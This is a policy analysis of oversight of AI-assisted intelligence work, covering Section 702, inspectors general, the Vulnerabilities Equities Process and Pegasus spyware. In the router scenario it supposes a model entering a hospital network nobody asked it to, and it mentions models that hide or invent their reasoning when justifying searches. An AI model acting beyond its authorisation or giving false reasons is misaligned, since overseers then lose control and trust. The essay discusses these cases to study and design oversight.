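The NSA's own lawyers are usually the first check on its analysts. They can see almost everything and can refuse a request before anyone acts on it, but they work for the same agency as the analysts.

Inspectors general have more independence. They audit a department from the inside and report to Congress as well as to the department's head, but they usually review actions after the fact and can only recommend changes. Their work can still be useful. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches for Americans on the scale of a few years earlier, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB).

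The inspectors' position has weakened, though. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and their successors know he could do it again. No inspector general seems to have published a review of the NSA's use of Mythos, although a classified one could exist.

### The intelligence committees

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant operations that haven't begun yet. The committees can't veto an operation, but they can call officials to closed hearings and write conditions into the yearly intelligence bill. For an especially sensitive covert action, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

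Members depend heavily on what the agencies tell them and usually can't repeat it. The Cato Institute quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, raising concerns about a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but the public can't judge whether he is right. When Senator Warner spoke openly about a classified test of Mythos in June, officials said he had misunderstood it, and outsiders had no way to check.

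Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, and Representative Jim Himes is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January. The change may not make the committee much tougher on the agencies. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) calls Himes the intelligence community's strongest ally in Congress.

### The surveillance court and Section 702

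Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Under the older parts of the act, the government must convince a judge that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for a whole programme once a year, and the agencies choose the targets. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies get the message, and they may search the collected messages for the American's name without a warrant.

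The court reviews how the agencies choose targets, how they search the data and how long they keep it. It can refuse approval until the government fixes a problem, which makes it the only outside body on this list that can stop something in advance. It also hears from an independent lawyer with a security clearance, whose participation in the yearly review became mandatory in 2024. These lawyers can make a difference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes how one persuaded the court to limit the sharing of Americans' names when agencies vet foreign travellers. (The article itself suspects that the limits go too far.)

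Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Some Republicans opposed it because the bill required no warrant for searches.

The lapse has changed little so far. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and that approval remains valid after the statute lapses, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Until then, the court keeps its power over the programme and can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the amount of foreign communications collected hadn't fallen substantially, according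 to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter. He still wanted a quick renewal because he worried that companies would begin refusing to cooperate.

Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the yearly defence bill, but by early December it was still unclear whether they would succeed. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might keep much of the surveillance but end the court's yearly review, which would be worse for oversight than either renewing the law or actually ending the programme.

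### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is supposed to have five members from both parties. It can read classified files and question officials, and it publishes what it can, but its recommendations are not binding. Its mandate covers counterterrorism but not espionage in general.

Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. A judge ruled that May that two of the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The two members were still contesting their firings in November 2026. Their lawyer argued that Congress had moved the board out of the president's office to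 make it independent, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026).

Their chances have probably got worse, because the Supreme Court's Slaughter decision has since widened the president's power to remove officials. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* quotes a White House official citing it to justify firing election commissioners.

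The board's only remaining member is Beth Williams, a Republican. Its staff released the Section 702 report in April and acknowledged in a footnote that no quorum had approved it. Critics call it Williams' solo publication, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports similar doubts from civil liberties groups. The report's numbers are useful and mostly come from sources that others can check. I'd put less weight on its favourable conclusions, because no other member was left to disagree with Williams. In 2023 the board's three Democrats had recommended, over her dissent, that a judge approve searches for Americans.

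The board's website lists no recent work on AI (PCLOB's *Events and Press*). A full board agreed to the Section 702 review in December 2024, before the firings, and one member probably could not start an equally large inquiry into AI.

### The auditors and the Wyden–Casar request

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, but it can't stop an intelligence operation. It has technical staff, some with security clearances, and most of its reports are public. However, a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence generally tells agencies to withhold information from GAO reviews of core intelligence work such as collection operations.

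On 21 August 2026, Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked GAO to examine how the federal government hacks Americans and to publish its findings. They want to know how agencies buy and secure hacking tools, how they ask courts for permission to hack, and what prevents employees from abusing the tools (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*). They also asked GAO to look at documented abuses. Federal investigators have hacked suspects for more than 25 years, but the government does not publish a yearly count of these hacks, as it does for wiretaps.

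This year a court sentenced a former senior official at the defence contractor L3Harris for stealing and selling hacking tools that the company had developed for the government. Exploits written by an AI model could be stolen and sold in much the same way.

The request concerns federal law enforcement, so the public would probably learn little about the NSA or Mythos from a GAO review. The review would still be worth having, because if GAO found that agencies can't say how often they hack people with ordinary tools, it would be hard to believe that they keep better records of what a model does.

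### A router and a name

Suppose an NSA analyst wants to read the messages of a foreign trade ministry. She gives a restricted model a copy of the software in the ministry's routers, and the model finds a flaw. The NSA uses the flaw to break in and starts collecting messages. One of them mentions an American engineer, so the analyst has the model search the agency's collected data for his name.

| Step | Who approves it | Who outside the executive branch may learn of it |
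|---|---|---|
| The model finds the flaw in a laboratory | The analyst's managers | **Nobody** |
| The NSA breaks into the ministry's router | NSA or Pentagon officials | The intelligence committees, if the agency considers it significant |
| The model searches messages from the router for the engineer's name | NSA officials, under rules approved by the attorney general | **Probably nobody**, unless the NSA reports a violation |
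| The model searches Section 702 data for the same name | NSA officials, under rules approved by the court | The court and the committees, mostly through statistics and reports of violations |
| The model also enters a hospital's network, which nobody asked it to do | Nobody | **Nobody**, unless the NSA notices and reports it |

The surveillance court has no role in the break-in. Spying on foreigners through equipment abroad generally falls under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, not the surveillance act. The government reviews whether to tell manufacturers about flaws it has found, but executive branch officials conduct that review too. If the military's Cyber Command carried out the break-in instead, the Pentagon might have to notify the defence committees within 48 hours, because a separate law requires this for sensitive military cyber operations.

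The engineer has the most protection in the fourth step. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that her search will find some, and design the search to avoid unnecessary results. The NSA also has to keep a record of the name she searched for. Different rules apply if she searches for the same name in the messages from the router, although how the NSA got his messages would make little difference to him.

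Even in the fourth step, the public would learn very little. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025, and the engineer's name would add one. PCLOB notes that this figure counts terms, not searches, so a model could search for his name a thousand times without raising it further. The NSA's part of the figure also leaves out searches of metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when.

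The FBI's searches get much closer attention. An FBI supervisor or lawyer approves each search for an American beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check it afterwards. But the FBI has access to data from only about 3% of the targets. The extra checks make sense because the FBI made most of the improper searches in the past, but the agency that reportedly uses Mythos faces lighter checks.

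### What a model changes

The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025. If each of the three checks on a term takes 20 minutes (my assumption), that is about 7,400 hours of work, or roughly four full-time employees for a year. If AI agents used a hundred times as many terms, the checks would need about 400 people. The FBI would have to check only a sample or have another model do the checking.

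The number may be so low partly because the searches are a nuisance to run. The FBI's total fell from 119,383 in 2022, and the Justice Department suggested that long forms, written justifications and fear of punishment for mistakes had discouraged staff from searching. PCLOB worries that this also prevents useful searches. A model could fill in the form in a second, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it, so agencies could lose this restraint without anyone changing a rule.

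A model can also repeat one mistake very quickly. In one six-month period, 5.29% of the FBI's searches broke the rules, mostly because a single analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst, the rate would have been 1.61%. If hundreds of copies of a model made the same mistake, auditors would eventually find it, but perhaps only after it had affected thousands of people.

The definition of a search is a bigger problem. The agencies define a query as using one or more terms to retrieve data, and the strictest rules apply when a term is likely to identify an American. Suppose the analyst doesn't type the engineer's name, but asks the model to read all the ministry's messages and list anyone who seems to be helping it. The engineer could be on that list. Government lawyers might or might not count this as a search for an American.

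Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. An FBI tool let agents use a menu to narrow their results to particular people. The bureau didn't treat this as a separate search at first, but the Justice Department later decided that it should. PCLOB also reports anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff now read through the data by hand instead of searching it, which it says could be "highly inefficient", though an AI model would do this reading efficiently.

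Written reasons for searches may also become less useful. When an analyst writes down why she needs a search, an auditor can ask her about it later. A model can write a convincing justification for almost any search, but that may not be why it chose the name it searched for. Developers have already found models that hide or invent their reasoning. An auditor could ask for the model's full instructions and a log of what it did, but only if someone decided beforehand to keep them.

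Overseers would also need to know how often the model makes mistakes. Committee members can ask for the results of the government's classified hacking tests, but few could judge whether a test was good. The surveillance court can also demand information, and often has, but only about programmes that come before it.

US law requires agencies to inform the congressional intelligence committees of significant intelligence failures, but each agency decides which failures are significant and can report only those it notices. OpenAI's staff, for example, missed warnings about their own agents for weeks.

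### The British system

Britain relies more on judges. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for interception or hacking, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner considers whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the agency can act first and get the commissioner's approval within a few days. The commissioners' office inspects the agencies afterwards.

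If the analyst worked for GCHQ and the engineer lived in Leeds, she would generally need a separate warrant to pick out his messages from data the agency had collected in bulk. American reformers have wanted a similar rule for nearly two decades, and British intelligence has evidently been able to operate under this one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the British rule protects people in Britain whatever their nationality and covers the content of messages but not the records of who contacted whom.

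The break-in would get less scrutiny. Under a 1994 law, a minister alone can authorise a hacking operation with no connection to Britain, and the commissioners review it later. Laboratory work to find the flaw would need no warrant. A warrant covers the intrusion, so a commissioner may not learn which model will analyse the results, or how reliable it is, unless the agency explains this or the commissioner asks.

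Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' policies, spending and past operations. It generally can't investigate ongoing operations, and the prime minister can remove secret material from its reports. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned publicly that a staff shortage threatened its work. People who think the agencies have spied on them unlawfully can complain to a special tribunal without having to prove it first.

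In 2024 Parliament amended the 2016 act, making it easier for agencies to keep large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that they could train AI on them. A commissioner approves the categories of data but not every dataset. Neither the commissioners nor the committee seems to have published any findings on the British services' reported use of Mythos. The commissioners' annual reports have tended to appear more than a year after the period they cover, so the report on 2026 may not come out until 2028.

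### The agencies' case

Intelligence officials say they already face more scrutiny than almost anyone else in government. They have a point about the FBI. A Justice Department audit of every search for Americans that the bureau had identified found that 98.66% complied with the rules in the first year after the 2024 reforms. PCLOB also found that the NSA followed the rules for choosing foreign targets at least 99.82% of the time between 2021 and 2024. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 law, according to a fact sheet from Himes.

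Supporters also say that reading data the government already holds isn't a new intrusion. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax office. The surveillance court has agreed several times. But unlike a taxpayer who has sent in a return, the engineer doesn't know that the NSA has his messages. Another federal court held in 2019 that such a search needs its own constitutional review, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter from Locke Step that favours a warrant rule.

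A more practical objection is that warrants could cause delay. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the NSA, told Congress in January not to require another warrant for information already collected when the subject is terrorism or espionage. PCLOB says it has learned of threats to people and infrastructure that the government averted partly through searches for Americans' information. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a warrant would have come too late.

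The agencies need secrecy, but they can brief eight cleared people without making the information public, and they can report that a model broke its instructions without naming the target.

The compliance figures are the agencies' best evidence, but they mainly cover searches that people run by typing in names. They therefore provide little evidence about a model that reads everything, and none about a model that strays inside a foreign network. The audit also covered only the searches that the FBI had identified. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702, testified in January that the bureau had failed to track all its searches, so the true total may be higher.

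### What Congress could change

The current dispute is mostly about warrants. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans, while a House bill would renew the law unchanged. In April, the House passed a compromise that would require FBI lawyers to approve searches, have the intelligence director's office conduct a monthly review of each FBI search, and impose criminal penalties for deliberate violations. The Senate voted against taking it up after Republicans attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

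In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that Wyden says he has never been so close to real reform. Himes apparently also thinks reform is getting closer, since he has urged the administration to settle before the new Congress produces "a very different 702".

A warrant rule would help the engineer if it also covered lists that a model makes without anyone typing his name. It wouldn't cover messages taken from the ministry's router or records that an agency buys. In November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to restrict such purchases as well. That restriction may matter more than the warrant once a model can read everything an agency buys.

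One proposal for checking the models themselves is to give outside evaluators security clearances and let them test a model in the form an agency uses, with the same safeguards switched off. The surveillance court's use of cleared lawyers shows that this kind of arrangement can work. The evaluators should report directly to the committees, because they would have a reason to soften their criticism if the agency hired them and received their reports first.

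Another option is a classified register of AI uses, listing for each one the model, the data it can read, the actions it can take on its own and the official who approved it. Unlike the yearly list under the 2024 framework, the register should go to the committees, so that members know what to ask about. It would need to cover laboratory work too, or the committees would not see the first step in the router case.

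Congress could also require a report whenever a model enters a network or opens data without its operator's authorisation, even if the agency considers the incident insignificant. A 48-hour deadline would match the existing rule for sensitive military cyber operations. Agencies would object that this produces too many trivial reports. It might at first, but those reports would show the committees how often the models exceed their authorisation.

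## How governments handle software flaws they keep secret

The United States has a written procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a zero-day or keep it for spying. ("Equities" is Washington's word for the interests that agencies have in a decision.) The procedure was in place well before AI models could write exploits. It is probably the closest precedent for letting an intelligence agency keep something dangerous that the public can't have.

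### The charter of 2017

The process dates from the Obama years, but the White House first published its charter on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release partly to allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government was withholding.

An agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The submission goes to a secretariat run by the NSA, which has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies still disagree after further talks, the decision goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly.

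Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the Pentagon, the CIA, the intelligence director's office, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Pentagon, its parent department. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Civilian departments can therefore outvote the Pentagon on software flaws. The executive order of June 2026 instead gives the NSA's director the final decision on which AI models count as covered frontier models.

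The charter tells agencies to consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or police work, taking into account whether they could get the same information another way. They also consider relations with companies and allies.

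The default is to disclose a flaw unless an agency can show "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. If the board decides to disclose it, the government should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. Rob Joyce ran the process for the White House in 2017 and had earlier led the NSA's hackers. He defended keeping some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

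The charter makes important exceptions, including for agreements with companies or foreign governments, which can limit what the United States may disclose. The FBI had shown how this can work in 2016, when it paid an outside firm to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone and then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The charter also excludes flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly and weaknesses caused by a badly configured device.

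### What is known of its operation

The charter calls for a yearly report with an unclassified summary, and a 2019 law requires one for the congressional intelligence committees. Very little of this has reached the public. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had first come up for review in an earlier year, but it didn't publish how many it kept secret. Some experts have estimated that the government holds around 200, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, but that estimate is from 2017.

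In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Makers had already fixed some of the rest. The percentage still isn't very reassuring, because an agency could reach 91% by disclosing 91 minor flaws and keeping nine severe ones.

Even less is public about 2025 and 2026. No count seems to have come out for either year, and there is no sign of a new charter. *After the Flood* (2026), by Michael Daniel and the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, argues that the process must change because AI will soon discover many more flaws. Daniel used to run the process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Healey also point out that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws they found.

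GCHQ published a British process similar to the American one in 2018. It also starts from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest, and flaws kept secret are reviewed at least once a year. Experts from the intelligence agencies assess each flaw first. The hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves. The centre is part of GCHQ, so the decision stays much closer to the intelligence agencies than it does in the United States. However, the judge who oversees British surveillance can review how GCHQ applies the process, and the American process has no equivalent oversight.

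### How long secret flaws last

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. The best public evidence on this comes from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and many of its products went to governments, so its collection is a plausible stand-in for an intelligence agency's.

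Three analysts read the group's code and documents to work out when it had found each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web to see whether anyone had since made it public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

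"Zero Days, Thousands of Nights", a 2017 RAND study, estimates that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its flaw is first discovered. A quarter last less than about 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. The figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years, so a rediscovery rate quoted without a time period can be misleading.

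The two main figures are somewhat inconsistent. A steady 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, while a life of 6.9 years suggests a yearly risk of 13 or 14%. This is probably partly because 5.7% is a median and the rate varied a lot from year to year. The estimated lifespans also come from only 127 of the exploits, because the records of the others were incomplete.

A more serious limit is that the study compares one private group with the public. A government mostly wants to know whether Russia or China has the same flaw, and neither country would announce it. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that inferring what rivals hold from public discoveries rests on a weak assumption. The sellers also removed 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share, and these may well have differed from the rest.

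The figures still support keeping more flaws secret than many critics would like. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock. Ablon and Bogart are more hesitant. Rare rediscovery could mean that software has so many flaws that fixing one barely helps, or that each flaw is very hard to find. But any chance that an enemy finds the same flaw may be too much if the damage would be severe.

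### EternalBlue and WannaCry

A flaw that an agency keeps secret can also become known without anyone rediscovering it. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A specially built message made Windows write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which let the sender run code on the machine without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. One former NSA employee compared it to fishing with dynamite because it collected so much intelligence.

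In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the leak as a major reason for the later demands for transparency. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew about the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools.

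On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Each infected computer looked for others with the same flaw, so WannaCry spread without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. NotPetya, an even more costly attack, used the same flaw in June.

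The fix had been available for two months by May 2017. Many victims should have installed it, as the NSA's defenders can argue, but two months is a short time for a hospital with old machines. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence that its staff considered exceptional, and nobody outside the agency can say how valuable that intelligence was.

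RAND's 5.7% chance of rediscovery doesn't account for this, because it excludes the chance that someone steals the whole collection at once. The charter's criteria do include how likely an adversary is to "acquire" a flaw. The White House published the charter partly because of these losses, according to The Washington Times (2017). But the agency whose security is in question would have to estimate the risk of theft. Contractors' employees can be a risk too, as in the recent case of the L3Harris official who sold hacking tools.

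### When a model finds thousands of flaws

The process was built to handle flaws that people find slowly. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and outside firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and more than 90% were real. If that rate holds for the rest, the scan found about 5,600 serious flaws.

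If an agency submitted 5,600 flaws to the American process, and someone in each of the ten departments spent 20 minutes on each one, the reviews would take about 18,700 hours. That is a year's work for roughly ten people, which a government can easily staff. The board's meeting time is the tighter limit. If the board met for eight hours every month and spent half an hour on each flaw, it would decide 192 a year and need 29 years for all 5,600. Even if the agencies agreed on 95% of them beforehand, the other 280 would take the board about a year and a half.

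AI models also raise the risk that others will rediscover a flaw that a government keeps secret. Niels Provos, who wrote the code in question, explains in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* that the flaw Mythos found in OpenBSD survived for 27 years partly because people assumed that others had already examined such old code. Boredom doesn't keep a model from searching old code, so other teams' models may find the same flaws.

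The first row of the table uses RAND's figure. The other rows are calculated from an invented example in which each team with a capable model has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, and the teams search independently.

| Who is searching | Chance that someone finds a given flaw in a year | Of 200 secret flaws, still secret after a year |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2002–2016 | 5.7% | 189 |
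| One team with a model | 10% | 180 |
| Three teams | 27% | 146 |
| Ten teams | 65% | 70 |

Real teams aren't independent. Those using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so a few flaws could stay secret much longer than the table suggests. But an agency that finds its flaws with Mythos is likely to hold ones that similar models also find. If others found 65% of them a year, they would find nearly a quarter within 90 days, and a yearly review would come too late for most of them.

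AI-discovered flaws may also be more dangerous on average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found them more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine, as with EternalBlue.

The falling cost of replacing a flaw also strengthens the case for disclosure. RAND estimated in a separate report that keeping at least five cyber weapons working in one programme would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, partly because nobody knows how long a flaw will last. If a model can find a substitute for a few thousand dollars, an agency loses much less by giving up any one flaw, which weakens the old argument that disclosure throws away years of work.

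However, disclosing thousands of flaws at once could do harm. Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that makers had fixed only 97 of Anthropic's open-source findings by May. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, and Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* warns that sorting through AI-written reports could delay fixes. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell below one day in 2026.

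Software makers can handle only so many flaws at once, so an agency would have to send them the worst ones first, ideally with a tested fix. But that limit doesn't justify using the remaining flaws for spying in the meantime.

The process could stay workable if the board reviewed only the flaws that an agency wants to keep. The rest would go to the software's makers in order of severity, without a meeting. The board's workload would then depend on how many flaws the agency wants for its operations, probably dozens or hundreds, rather than on how many the model finds. The agency would have to make a case for each one, and the board could set its approval to expire after a few months. The charter already comes close to this system by exempting from review the flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly.

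### Flaws that Mythos finds inside the NSA

No public source seems to show whether flaws found by Mythos inside the NSA go through the process. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, covers the June reports of what the model found in the government's own systems, but those reports didn't show what happened to the flaws afterwards. Some may have been configuration mistakes, which the charter excludes. If others were in commercial software, companies and hospitals that use it have the same flaws.

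As written, the charter should apply to flaws found by an AI model, since it covers newly discovered flaws however an agency finds them. But a model makes it less clear when a flaw counts as discovered. Mythos can produce thousands of reports that nobody has checked, and an agency could argue that it hasn't discovered a flaw until a person confirms it. The unchecked reports could then sit in a database for months without going through the charter's process, and they would still be valuable to anyone who stole them.

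An agency with a model like Mythos might not need to store flaws. In the RAND study, the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days, while Anthropic's engineers got a working exploit from Mythos overnight. The NSA could look for a flaw when an operation needs one and use it before the board's next monthly meeting. Under the charter, agencies must submit flaws as soon as practicable, which allows some delay.

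The exception for agreements with companies might also apply if the NSA's agreement with Anthropic restricts what either side may say about joint work. No public evidence suggests that it does, and Anthropic has good reason to want the flaws fixed, but the agreement is secret.

How the government handles flaws found by AI models matters most for the NSA's reported search of Microsoft products with Mythos, because so many people use that software. The government could clear up much of the uncertainty without naming any flaws by adding to its yearly count how many flaws AI models found, how many of those it disclosed and how many it kept secret.

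## Spyware and face recognition sold only to governments

An agency that can't find software flaws itself can buy a finished product that exploits them. The best known is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus can copy what is on a phone and turn the phone into a recording device. Some attacks, which researchers call "zero-click", work without the owner touching anything. NSO doesn't reveal its customers but says it sells only to foreign governments, with the approval of Israel's defence ministry, according to Politis' *H Meta κατηγορεί τον δημιουργό του Pegasus για νέες επιχειρήσεις υποκλοπών*.

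Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people from photographs, ended up with mostly government customers for a different reason, a 2022 court settlement. Both cases offer evidence on whether checking the buyer is enough to make a dangerous tool safe.

### What approved governments did with Pegasus

NSO argues that its vetted customers use Pegasus against terrorism and serious crime, and some surely do. But because NSO keeps its customers secret, it can't easily point to a particular plot that Pegasus helped stop, so the public record consists mostly of abuses.

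In 2019, Pegasus users targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp accounts in 20 countries, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. Politis reports that at least 100 of the targets, or about one in 14, were journalists, human rights activists or other members of civil society. Many of the others may have been dangerous people, but nobody has published a full list.

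Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that the staff of El Faro, a news outlet in El Salvador, were targeted at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. Their lawyers say the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. If so, the spyware customer probably wanted to know what the journalists were about to publish.

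Researchers also found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Washington Post contributor whom Saudi agents killed in Turkey in 2018, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

Infostart's *Az ICE elismerte* (2026) reports that a European Parliament inquiry found that 14 EU member states had bought Pegasus. Hungary used it on journalists and public figures, and the inquiry rejected the government's argument that national security justified this.

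The vetting kept Pegasus away from ordinary criminals, but it did much less to stop governments that wanted to watch their critics. NSO says it has taken steps to prevent abuse and isn't responsible for what customers do with the product. Israel's defence ministry could have refused the licences, but a defence ministry can also have diplomatic reasons to approve a sale, even if the buyer mistreats its journalists.

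### What happened to NSO afterwards

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) bases the decision on evidence that NSO supplied spyware to foreign governments. The fuller statement in The Washington Times (2021) adds that these governments used the tools against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, and to pursue critics abroad.

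American companies need a special licence to sell parts to NSO, according to an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. NSO said it was "dismayed" because its products supported American security by preventing terrorism.

The listing was still in force in June 2026, but NSO has been trying to have it removed. The company has hired an ally of President Trump as chairman and is lobbying his administration. It also says American investors have bought it, though KUNR couldn't determine the deal's status. The administration has already lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator, a rival product.

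WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sued NSO over the 2019 attacks, and a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, thought this excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users again (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced sum is less than $3,000 per account, and it goes to Meta rather than to the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked.

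Meta returned to court in June 2026, alleging that NSO had broken the injunction. Its *Fighting Spyware* (2026) describes links that led users to malicious websites, and test accounts that Meta attributed to NSO. Fewer than ten people received the links, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, and Meta says it stopped the campaign before any phone was infected.

Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's evidence came from one of its investigators, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO tests. Meta didn't want to explain in detail how he had recognised them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to hide better. Hamilton replied that Meta had taken "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit in 2024 for a similar reason. Secrecy therefore protects the seller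 even when the victim is a large company with its own investigators.

Individual victims have had less success in court. On 30 September a federal judge in California dismissed the El Faro journalists' suit against NSO Group, finding too weak a connection to California, although the journalists said the attacks had passed through computers there. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* announces an appeal. The journalists had asked the court to make NSO name the customer behind the attacks, and six years after the first ones they still don't officially know who it was.

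### The American order on spyware

The United States also restricted its own purchases. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware against a target if the spyware poses significant risks to the government's security or of improper use by foreigners.

An agency must consider the seller's other customers. It counts against a product if a foreign government has used it, or anything else from the same company, to intimidate journalists or dissidents. Sales to governments that systematically repress their people also count against it. A seller can improve its position by cancelling those contracts or helping the United States stop the abuse.

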